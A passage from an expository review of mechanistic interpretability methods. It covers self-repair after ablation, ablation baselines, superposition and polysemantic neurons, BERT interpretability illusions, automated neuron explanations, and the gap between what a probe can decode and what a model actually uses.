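Here "own" is the component's support at a dose of zero, and the gain γ is the change in its support per unit of dose. For one neuron in the language model Mistral, own was −0.39 and γ was −0.40. With the core intact, the line puts the neuron's support at −0.79, so it counts against the correct verdict. An ablation that brought the core to a dose of zero would raise the neuron's support by 0.40, to −0.39, but it would still count against the correct verdict.

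Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, which is the basis for saying that 68 of 81 follow the law. Only 52 of these had negative slopes, meaning that they compensated for the damage. The other 16 gave less support as the core's signal weakened, which adds to the damage. The significance test also didn't test whether the relationship was straight. At intermediate doses left out of the fit, the lines explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model, and curves fitted the same points considerably better. The results support a smooth, roughly linear response and count against a sudden switch, but they do not show that the response is exactly linear.

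A negative slope also does not prove that a component opposed the core before the damage. The component u − x has a negative slope, but it contributes nothing in the intact model and supplies the full answer when x is missing. This is a gradual form of self-repair in McGrath's sense. Only the component's contribution at a dose of +1 can show opposition. Many of the components Ahmad and colleagues tested did oppose the verdict at that dose, but some with negative slopes did not.

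### Where the two accounts conflict

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair probably comes from several unrelated processes, whereas Ahmad and colleagues think most of it comes from one. The newer paper also offers a reason for the noise in earlier results, which is that setting a neuron to zero gives a different dose for each pair of statements. If the neuron's activity is 3 on a true statement and −3 on the false version, zero is the midpoint and the dose is 0. If the activities are 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2 and zero gives a dose of −2, so a researcher who meant to delete the signal has pushed it well past its value for the false statement.

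This could explain part of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw, but they studied heads on ordinary text, where inputs have no natural opposite. The newer evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, with the verdict read from a single token. The researchers also chose to test components whose weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsity.

They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small and its name task, using two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven were backup name movers. The head with by far the steepest slope was one that Wang and colleagues had already found to work against the right name. Two other backup heads showed no measurable response. This extends the result to a second task and to attention heads, though the experiment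 covered only one sentence pattern in one small model.

The papers' estimates for normalisation also seem to conflict. It accounts for around 30 per cent of the apparent compensation in one and at most 4.5 per cent in the other. The lower figure comes from checking three neurons, one in each of three models, while swapping the core's activity towards its value on the opposite statement. Such a swap need not shorten the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that deletion tends to shorten it, and that their bound does not carry over to deletion. Both figures could therefore be right, the earlier one for ordinary ablations and the lower one for swaps. The lower figure still shows that some apparent compensation remains when normalisation plays almost no part.

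### Choosing what to put in a component's place

Researchers who ablate a component must replace its output with something, and their choice of replacement affects how much damage and repair they measure.

| Ablation | What the model receives instead | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing from the component | Zero may be far from any output the component normally gives |
| Mean | The component's average output over a set of inputs | The result depends on which inputs the researcher averages |
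| Resample | The component's output on a different input | Results vary between substitutes, so the researcher needs many |
| Optimal | The constant output that harms performance least | The researcher has to search for a constant for each component |

Later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one, so replacing that output with zero can cause damage unrelated to the information it carried. This resembles the songbird case, where silencing one region disturbed another. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used the mean instead. They averaged over sentences with three different names, because averaging over sentences from the name task itself would have kept useful information, such as the fact that one name appears twice.

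Zero ablation can also make a head look less important than it is. Rushing and Nanda compared zero, mean and resampling ablation on one head in a small model, using the tokens where the head's direct effect was greatest. The normalisation step amplified the remaining logits on every token with zero ablation, on 98.75 per cent of tokens with mean ablation and on 90.66 per cent with resampling. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping.

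Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that best preserves the model's performance, so the score excludes damage caused only by a badly chosen substitute. It measures how well the rest of the model performs without the component's information. It does not prevent self-repair: later components can still compensate, so a component with a good backup will still score low.

### Holding the rest of the model still

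Researchers can prevent compensation by holding constant the components that might provide it. Path patching does this by changing the signal only along a chosen path. If that path runs directly from a head to the output, the backup heads never receive the altered signal, so they cannot respond to it. Rushing and Nanda suggest path patching and freezing the normalisation factor for a different purpose, which is to keep an intervention from pushing the model too far from its normal activity.

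Patching only a head's direct route to the output misses any effect the head has through other heads. In GPT-2 small, for example, some heads help by steering the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues therefore had to work backwards, finding the heads that directly affected the output, then the heads that affected those, and so on. Path patching on an intact model also gives little sign of backup heads that are not yet contributing. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only by combining path patching with a knockout.

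How much compensation matters depends on the purpose of the study. Researchers looking for the parts of a model involved in a task only need to separate important components from unimportant ones. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they may still stand out even when compensation hides much of their effect. But researchers who rank components by how much damage their removal causes can get the order wrong if some have better backups than others.

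### Lesions at several sites

The direct way to detect an OR gate is to remove components in combination. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing them singly takes 144 ablations. Testing every pair takes 10,296, and every group of three takes 487,344. There are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets of heads, even without counting the MLP layers or the different positions in the text.

Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they checked their explanation of the name task, which involved 26 heads. With every other head knocked out, these 26 achieved 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. But a partial explanation can pass this test. In an OR gate, an explanation that contains only unit A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, even though it omits B. They therefore added a criterion called completeness, which requires the explanation and the full model to perform about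 equally well after the same components are removed from both. The A-only explanation fails because removing A leaves it with nothing, while the full network still works through B.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested only a sample. The explanation looked complete when they removed heads at random or removed all the heads of one type. They then used a greedy search, which builds a set by repeatedly adding the head that most increases the gap between the explanation and the full model. The search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The redundancy involved heads of different types, so grouping heads by their apparent function was not enough to reveal it.

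Another approach summarises many joint lesions with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The researcher removes the components one after another, records how much performance drops with each removal, and averages each component's drop over all possible orders. In the OR gate, the first removal has no effect and the second eliminates all performance. Each unit comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a value of ½, whereas single ablations would have given both zero.

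The averages still do not show how the units work together. Two units that independently supply half of the performance each also get ½, as do two units in an AND gate, where the network fails if either is missing. To tell these cases apart, we can subtract the summed damage of the two single ablations from the damage of the joint ablation. This gives 1 for the OR gate, 0 for the independent units and −1 for the AND gate. Researchers can estimate Shapley values by sampling orders instead of trying them all, but measuring interactions between components multiplies the work again. Checking every pair of heads would also miss three units that can all replace one another, since every pair would score zero.

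## Reading single neurons when features share them

Ablation measures what a network loses without a neuron, but not what the neuron represents. To find that out, researchers often search a large set of inputs for the ones that activate the neuron most, and name it after what those inputs have in common. If a neuron's twenty strongest responses are all to pictures of dogs, they call it a dog neuron.

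A neuron's strongest responses can be a small and unusual part of what it does. Suppose a neuron in a language model is active on 1,000 words in a body of text, and its 50 strongest responses are all to years. The label "years" then fits 5 per cent of those words, and someone who reads only the top 50 learns nothing about the other 950. Reading all 1,000 would fix this, but it would not fix the deeper problem that the network may not represent its features with single neurons.

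### From favourite stimuli to functions

The practice of interpreting single neurons comes from recordings of single brain cells. Hubel and Wiesel mapped a cell's receptive field, the part of the visual field in which light affects the cell, and looked for the pattern that made it fire most. In 1972 Horace Barlow turned this reasoning into a "neuron doctrine". He proposed that each high-level sensory cell stands for a particular pattern in the world, and that faster firing indicates greater certainty that the pattern is present. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count Barlow among the researchers who proposed that the brain represents objects with highly selective cells, such as those for faces.

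Neuroscientists later found that many cells have mixed selectivity, meaning their response depends on a combination of properties. Suppose cell M fires when an animal sees cue A during task 1 or cue B during task 2, while cell T fires throughout task 1 whatever the cue. Averaged over the two tasks, each cell responds equally to both cues, so neither tuning curve favours one. But together the cells identify the cue. If both are firing, for example, the cue must be A.

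According to Hu and colleagues, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues showed in 2013 that they could still decode the details of a task from a population of cells in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the cells that were individually selective for those details. Neuroscience therefore already had evidence against relying on the single-cell approach when interpretability researchers borrowed it.

The stimulus a neuron appears to prefer also depends on which stimuli the researcher presents. Bae, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles*, showed this with a network trained to sort photographs into ten classes. Its truck unit responded most to trucks, and whether a picture showed a truck explained 61 per cent of the variance in its activity. When they left trucks out of the analysis, the unit appeared to prefer cars. Whether a picture showed a car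 explained 30 per cent of the variance, and the result was highly statistically significant, but a significance test cannot detect that the best stimulus is missing.

Another simulation used pictures of cats with one veterinary hospital's logo added and pictures of dogs with another's. A network trained on these pictures distinguished cats from dogs 78 per cent of the time, up from 38 per cent without the logos. But its cat and dog units responded mainly to the logos, even though every picture that excited the cat unit could have contained a cat.

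The same problem affects the best-known example in neuroscience. Bae and colleagues describe a study that showed awake macaques a much wider range of patterns than usual. Many cells in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex were highly selective for corners, curves and junctions. Most of these cells were also tuned to the angle of a line, so an experiment that used only lines would have produced the traditional answer that they respond to lines at particular angles.

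### Three features in two neurons

A wider range of stimuli would not be enough if the network uses superposition, which means representing more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer units and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the strength of each feature, h is the activity of the compressed layer, and x′ is the network's reconstruction of x. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b contains an adjustable constant for each feature. To reconstruct a feature's strength, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adds the feature's constant, and sets negative results to zero.

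Suppose a network has to store three equally common features, A, B and C, in two neurons. Elhage and colleagues explain that the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

- A at (1, 0)
- B at (−0.5, 0.87)
- C at (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. If only A is present, the activity is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. With the constants set to zero, ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, the correct values for the three features. The same is true when only B or only C is present, so two neurons can store three features without error as long as the features appear one at a time.

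The network makes errors when features occur together. If A and B are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the network recovers each at only half its true strength. If all three are present, they cancel out, and the activity is (0, 0), the same as when none are present. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of error interference.

Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how sparse the features are, meaning how rarely they occur. Suppose each feature is either fully present or absent, independently of the others. If each is present in 5 per cent of inputs, two or more coincide in only 0.7 per cent of inputs, and the triangle's squared error averages about 0.004. A network that instead gave A and B a neuron each, and always output the average for C, would have an error of about 0.048. If each feature is present half the time, the triangle does worse, with an error of 0.56 against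 0.25.

The trained networks followed this pattern. With five features and two units, a network stored only the two most important features when features were usually present. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the unwanted values of −0.5 would remain in the output, and storing more features than it has dimensions never helps a purely linear network.

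Larger layers have much more room for features to share neurons. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features can then overlap much less than in the triangle.

The first two columns of this table show the responses we would record from the two neurons if we presented one feature at a time. The last two columns show the responses for the same network after a rotation.

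| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, rotated 45° | Neuron 2, rotated 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.26 | −0.97 |

In the original network, someone who looked only at the strongest responses would call neuron 1 an A neuron and neuron 2 a B neuron. They would find no neuron for C, although the network recovers C just as well as the others. The labels would also be incomplete, because an activity of 0.5 in neuron 1 could mean that A is present at half strength or that A and B are both fully present. Setting neuron 1 to zero would delete A and also weaken B and C by a quarter.

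### Rotating the axes

Even these partial labels depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating all three directions by 45 degrees preserves the angles between them and the dot products that the network uses to recover the features. If O is a rotation, then (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, so the network gives the same output for every input. But neuron 1 now responds positively to A and C, and neuron 2 to A and B. A activates both neurons most strongly, so there is no longer a "B neuron".

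The same is true of a transformer's residual stream, because changes to the layers' weights could compensate for a rotation. A single coordinate of the stream therefore need not mean anything, even if the inputs that give it the highest values clearly have something in common.

The optimiser can still single out some axes of the stream, as the outlier coordinates suggest. The argument fails in the hidden layer of an MLP, where a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately.

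Elhage and colleagues tested how such a function affects superposition by adding a ReLU to the compressed layer of their toy model, which they gave ten features and five neurons. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When features were somewhat rarer, the three most important each had their own neuron, while the next three shared the remaining two. When features were present less than about 8 per cent of the time, every neuron was polysemantic, meaning that it responded to several unrelated features. Features tend to align with single neurons in a privileged basis, but sparsity favours sharing neurons, so one layer can contain both readable and unreadable neurons.

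Researchers can't tell from a toy model how much superposition there is in a real one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are common in these models, but they do not prove that a model has too few neurons for its features. Barez and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that polysemantic neurons can also form when there are enough neurons for every feature. Whatever the cause, a polysemantic neuron is equally hard to name.

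### A BERT neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran into the problem while trying to name neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. In each of several datasets, they found the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer. Those from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. Those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each set seemed to have an obvious theme, and someone who had used only one dataset would have had little reason to doubt it.

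To find out how common this was, the researchers took sets of ten sentences from four collections of text and asked two people to look for a pattern in each set. The annotators did not know whether they were seeing the sentences that most excited a neuron, the ones furthest along a random direction, or ten sentences chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in:

- 80 per cent of the sets for neurons
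- 82 per cent of the sets for random directions
- 14 per cent of the random sets

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

The result for random directions is the most informative. If BERT's individual neurons had their own meanings, they should have been easier to interpret than random directions. They weren't, and the rotation argument explains why. Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of the vector that the final layer produces for a special marker at the start of each sentence. These are coordinates of the residual stream, where the architecture gives little reason to expect single axes to be special. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against assigning meanings to single coordinates of the stream, but it did not test the neurons inside BERT's MLP layers.

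Bolukbasi and colleagues found that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, which helps explain why random directions produce such convincing patterns. The sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close together and so resemble each other. The researchers also found that the four collections occupied separate regions of the space, so that even a simple classifier could tell them apart. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore lie in a different region for each collection. The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual 10 per cent of sentences, so a few strange sentences do not fully explain it, although the most unusual 1 per cent of the Quora questions accounted for 48 per cent of the top positions.

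Some of the patterns probably came from the annotators, since one of the six found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction and another found only 0.56. This can't account for the main result, because the same people found far fewer patterns in random sets.

Some directions kept their meaning across collections. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activity and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs met this test, against 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent met it in all four collections, still far more than expected by chance. The words that met it most often were common ones like "can", "is" and "are".

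The obvious precaution is to test a label on several kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one specific next token. It argued that they may escape the illusion because the prompts that activated each one came from at least two parts of a varied collection. The paper conceded that a neuron could still be misread if its strongest responses all came from one kind of text.

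### Explanations written by a language model

Large language models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many to name by hand, so in 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the naming. They gave GPT-4 passages of text marked with the activity of a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, and asked it to describe what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity on other passages from the description alone. The closer the prediction was to the real activity, the higher the description scored. The team did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers. Just over 1,000 had a description that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

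A high score means that a description predicts a neuron's activity well on the passages used for scoring, but it does not establish that the neuron stands for the concept described. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested this stronger claim in two ways. The observational test required the neuron to be active on all text that referred to the concept and on no other text. The description "years" would fail if the neuron were inactive on "1987" or active on prices. In the intervention test, the researchers changed the neuron's activity to see whether the model relied on the neuron to handle the concept.

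Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates on the observational test, and the neurons had little to no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts. Huang and colleagues questioned whether neurons are the best thing to explain and whether ordinary language is a good way to explain them.

The observational test is strict, and a neuron may fail it because the description is poor. The neuron could still respond consistently to something that has no short name in English. The causal result is harder to dismiss, because a neuron that stands for a concept should have some influence on how the model handles it. But a single neuron's influence could be hard to detect if many neurons represent the same concept, or if later layers compensate for the change. The study is good evidence that the descriptions should not be taken at face value, and weaker evidence that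 the neurons have no consistent function.

### Neurons with readable effects

Other experiments have found neurons that have both a recognisable meaning and an effect on behaviour. Removing the bed unit from the place classifier, for example, most impaired its recognition of youth hostels and bedrooms. Hu and colleagues also cite David Bau and colleagues (2020), who found interpretable units in image networks and changed the networks' behaviour by manipulating those units. Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the choice of what to study, whether a neuron, a direction or a larger group, as a hypothesis to test.

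In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Wes Gurnee and colleagues measured whether features in language models were concentrated in single neurons or spread across several. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, but they trained sparse probes limited to a few neurons or just one. If a single neuron predicts a feature about as well as a larger group does, the feature is probably concentrated in that neuron. In the early layers, many features were spread over combinations of polysemantic neurons. The middle layers contained neurons that seemed dedicated to the general context, such as whether the text was in French.

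The most favourable recent evidence for reading single neurons comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied how the open model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should score "have" above "has". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the gap between the two scores, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced the activity of the rest with averages. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the gap, counting the same neuron at different positions in the text separately. They needed about as many features when they used sparse autoencoders instead.

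Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the wrong axes. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activity, then multiplies it by a matrix to produce the output that it adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies had used the coordinates of that output, which have no privileged basis. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, they needed about 100 times fewer components. We would expect this from the rotation argument, and they give the same explanation. The remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders closed when they switched to a better method of estimating each neuron's effect.

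They then looked at individual neurons while the model answered questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method picked out 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

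Across 50 such questions, the researchers multiplied the activity of one neuron in the "say a capital" group by values from 0 to 2. In most cases, changing this neuron alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that neurons had little effect on the concepts in their descriptions. The models may explain part of the difference, since GPT-2 XL, which Huang and colleagues studied, is much older and smaller. But the studies also chose their neurons differently. Huang and colleagues started with descriptions and tested whether the neurons affected the concepts described. Arora and colleagues started with neurons that already appeared to influence a particular answer, then used the descriptions to interpret them. The second approach is much more likely to find a strong effect.

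Even then, the descriptions fitted only loosely. The description of one neuron in the "Dallas" group mentioned mainly Houston, and the description of one in the "say Austin" group was "words ending in 'un'". The researchers picked the 23 neurons by hand and tested the capital neuron only on questions about capitals, so it may do other things in other text. The experiments show that single neurons can have predictable effects within a task, but not that each neuron has one meaning everywhere. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete account of a task still involves too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

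## Decoding accuracy read as evidence of use

A probe can combine the activity of every unit in a layer, so it can work even when single neurons have no readable meaning. If a probe can predict the tense of a sentence from a layer's activity, the layer probably contains information about tense. Many researchers went further and concluded that the network uses this information to do its task. Brain-imaging researchers had often made the same inference about the brain from multi-voxel pattern analysis.

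### A variable that can be read but does nothing

Suppose a layer has two units with activities a and b, which vary independently, and the rest of the network computes:

output = a

A probe that puts all its weight on the second unit recovers b perfectly, but we could set b to any value without changing the output. The probe's accuracy shows that the layer contains b, but doesn't show whether later layers use it.

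The unused variable need not have its own unit. Suppose the two units instead hold h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, and the next layer computes (h₁ + h₂)/2, which is again a. A probe can recover b as (h₁ − h₂)/2. Both units carry b and affect the output, yet b still has no effect on the output. Ablating a unit would be misleading here, because setting h₁ to zero leaves an output of (a − b)/2, which depends on b. To test whether the network uses b, we have to change b without changing a, by moving the activity along the direction (1, −1).

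Neuroscientists had warned about this inference. In 2019 Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein criticised what they called the "decoder's dictum", the idea that decoding information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They objected that a classifier may use information that the brain does not. Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues (2018) could decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those areas yielded information that also predicted how quickly people categorised the object.

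### Decoder weights and the location of a signal

Even when a decoder finds information that matters, its weights do not show where that information is. Stefan Haufe and colleagues explained why in 2014. Suppose we take two measurements, where the signal and the noise are independent:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

If x₁ is the signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise alone, the best decoder of the signal is x₁ − x₂. With a signal of 3 and noise of 5, the measurements are 8 and 5, and subtracting them recovers the 3. The decoder gives x₂ as much weight as x₁, although x₂ contains nothing about the signal. Someone who took the weights to show where the signal is would wrongly conclude that it is in both measurements.

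Haufe and colleagues called the weights a filter, which describes how to extract the signal, and distinguished it from a pattern, which describes how each measurement varies with the signal. For a decoder with one output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each measurement with that output. In the example, x₁ covaries with the decoded signal and x₂ does not, so the pattern is (1, 0), whereas the filter is (1, −1). Mapping the pattern instead of the filter correctly shows which measurements vary with the signal, but not whether anything downstream uses it.

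In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with a language model. They fitted several probes to the same data, varying only the penalty on large weights, and all reached at least 98 per cent training accuracy. But of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe, about 23 were also in the top 30 under a weak penalty, 18 under a stronger one, and only 4 under the strongest. The features the probe appeared to rely on therefore depended on a setting that barely affected its accuracy.

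### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is a trained model, so it may do well because of what it learned from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model that represents each word as a vector that depends on context. Their probes predicted which of 45 parts of speech each word belonged to. For comparison, they created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

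They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. This measure is unrelated to class selectivity.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one at identifying parts of speech, but far better at memorising random labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may be easier to identify from the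 first layer, which would help a probe even if the layer represented grammar no better.

Other researchers doubted that the control task measured what it was meant to. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argued that the task is too unlike language. In real sentences "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best a probe can do is memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. It scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which made it the least selective of the probes compared by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The measure attributes success on the control task entirely to the probe, on the assumption that the model's activity contains no information about the random labels. But the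 labels depend on the word's identity, which the activity usually does contain.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the probe and the labels it predicts. A probe that has memorised thousands of words needs a long description, even if its accuracy is perfect.

Researchers still use control tasks and have adapted them to other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether an intervention that used a particular hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Interventions that used states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of the main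 probes beat their controls, so they had picked up more than position.

These methods help separate what is in the layer from what the probe has learned, but they cannot establish that the network uses what is in the layer. In the two-unit example, the probe for b is as simple as a probe can be and would pass any of these tests.

### Properties that training never required

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task that did not require a particular property. The task was to classify whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. In one version of the training set, both main verbs in every pair were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose the right answer. The researchers then trained a probe to distinguish past from present tense in other sentences, where guessing would be right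 half the time.

In one type of network, the probe's accuracy for tense was 82.79 per cent when tense had been constant in training, and 82.93 per cent when the network had been trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The results were similar for whether the subject or object of a sentence was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When the researchers started with random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.48 to 61.4 per cent, but it stayed above chance and was still about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

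They also built an artificial task in which a network decided whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at a random place in half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the answer. A smaller network did the task just as well, but the probe was less accurate. This suggests that a network with spare capacity may keep irrelevant information because training does not penalize keeping it.

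These were small networks from before transformers became standard, so the percentages may not apply to current language models. But the results show that a probe can be just as accurate when the network's task didn't require the property.

### Removing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used probes to decide what to ablate. If w is the direction that a linear probe reads, they subtract the part of the activity h that lies along it:

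h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

In the first two-unit example, the probe for b reads the direction (0, 1), so removing that direction turns (a, b) into (a, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. In a real network, other directions may carry the same property. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a linear probe did barely better than always guessing the most common answer.

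They did this to the final layer of BERT, which has 768 dimensions, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows four of the six properties they tested.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before (%) | After removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
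| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.34 | 264 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.53 | 133 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 738 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |

The probe for the start of a phrase was 26 percentage points better than guessing the most common answer, but BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was removed. The probe for types of name was only 7 points better than guessing, but removing that information did substantial damage. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable relationship with the damage (p = 0.871), though with six data points only a very strong relationship would have shown up. The result for grammatical relations is less informative than it looks, because removing them took away nearly the whole representation space, and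 removing the same number of random directions did almost as much damage.

The finding about phrases applies only to one layer and one task. The task was easy because BERT's input included the word it was predicting. With the word hidden, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.71 to 56.89 per cent, slightly more than random removal did. Removing it from some of the middle layers also had a small effect, so BERT may use the information before the final layer. With the word hidden, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the end of the network.

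Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma raised a more general objection in 2022. A probe uses anything that helps it predict a property, including other features correlated with it, so removing the probe's direction can damage those features as well. Suppose a network's output equals a, but a and b are correlated in the probe's training data, and the probe for b settles on the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). If a and b are both 1, removing this direction turns (1, 1) into (0.16, −0.12). The output falls from 1 to 0.16, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses b.

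Elazar and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. After removing a property, they gave BERT its correct value as an extra input and retrained the output stage. Word-prediction accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but reached only 73.78 per cent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had probably removed other information too. They acknowledged that accuracy could recover even if the removal had damaged something else, because the model might use the extra input to compensate.

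The opposite error is also possible, because backups and self-repair can hide the effect of removing information. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers still recovered it with accuracy only about 6 to 13 points below normal. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may rebuild the property from what is left. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that unchanged performance does not prove that a model ignores the information.

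Sometimes researchers cannot find a clean way to remove a property. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied two models that have separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Weakening one direction associated with the generation pathway hurt performance on spatial problems given as text more than on logic problems given as text, by 16.8 percentage points in one model and 8.0 in the other. Probes also found spatial information in the understanding pathway, but removing directions there caused broad damage. The models may still have used that information, but it was too mixed with other information for the experiment to isolate it.

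### Counting objects in a vision transformer

In activation patching, researchers copy a component's activity from a run on one input into a run on another, rather than deleting a property, and see whether the output changes to match the first input. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared this test with probing in a 12-layer vision transformer that they had trained to count up to ten shapes in an image. The model has a token for each patch of the image and an extra one, called CLS, which gathers information from the patches and supplies the answer.

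In one experiment, the first image contained a square and a rectangle, and the second contained only the square. The researchers ran the model on the second image but replaced the activity of the square's token with its activity from the first. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the square was the same in both images. Copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1.

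The probe results differed greatly from the patching results. In the middle layers, where patching an object's token flipped the answer, the probe read the total count from that token poorly. In the final layers, its accuracy rose above 90 per cent, but patching the token no longer had an effect. For the CLS token, the probe was already about 90 per cent accurate in the middle layers, although patching the token changed the answer only in the final layers.

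The inactive object tokens are a real instance of b in the two-unit example. After the last attention layer, nothing in an object's token can reach the CLS token, so the count there cannot affect the answer, however easily a probe can read it. The early CLS result probably has a different explanation. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers are still writing information from the object tokens into CLS, so a patched value does not last.

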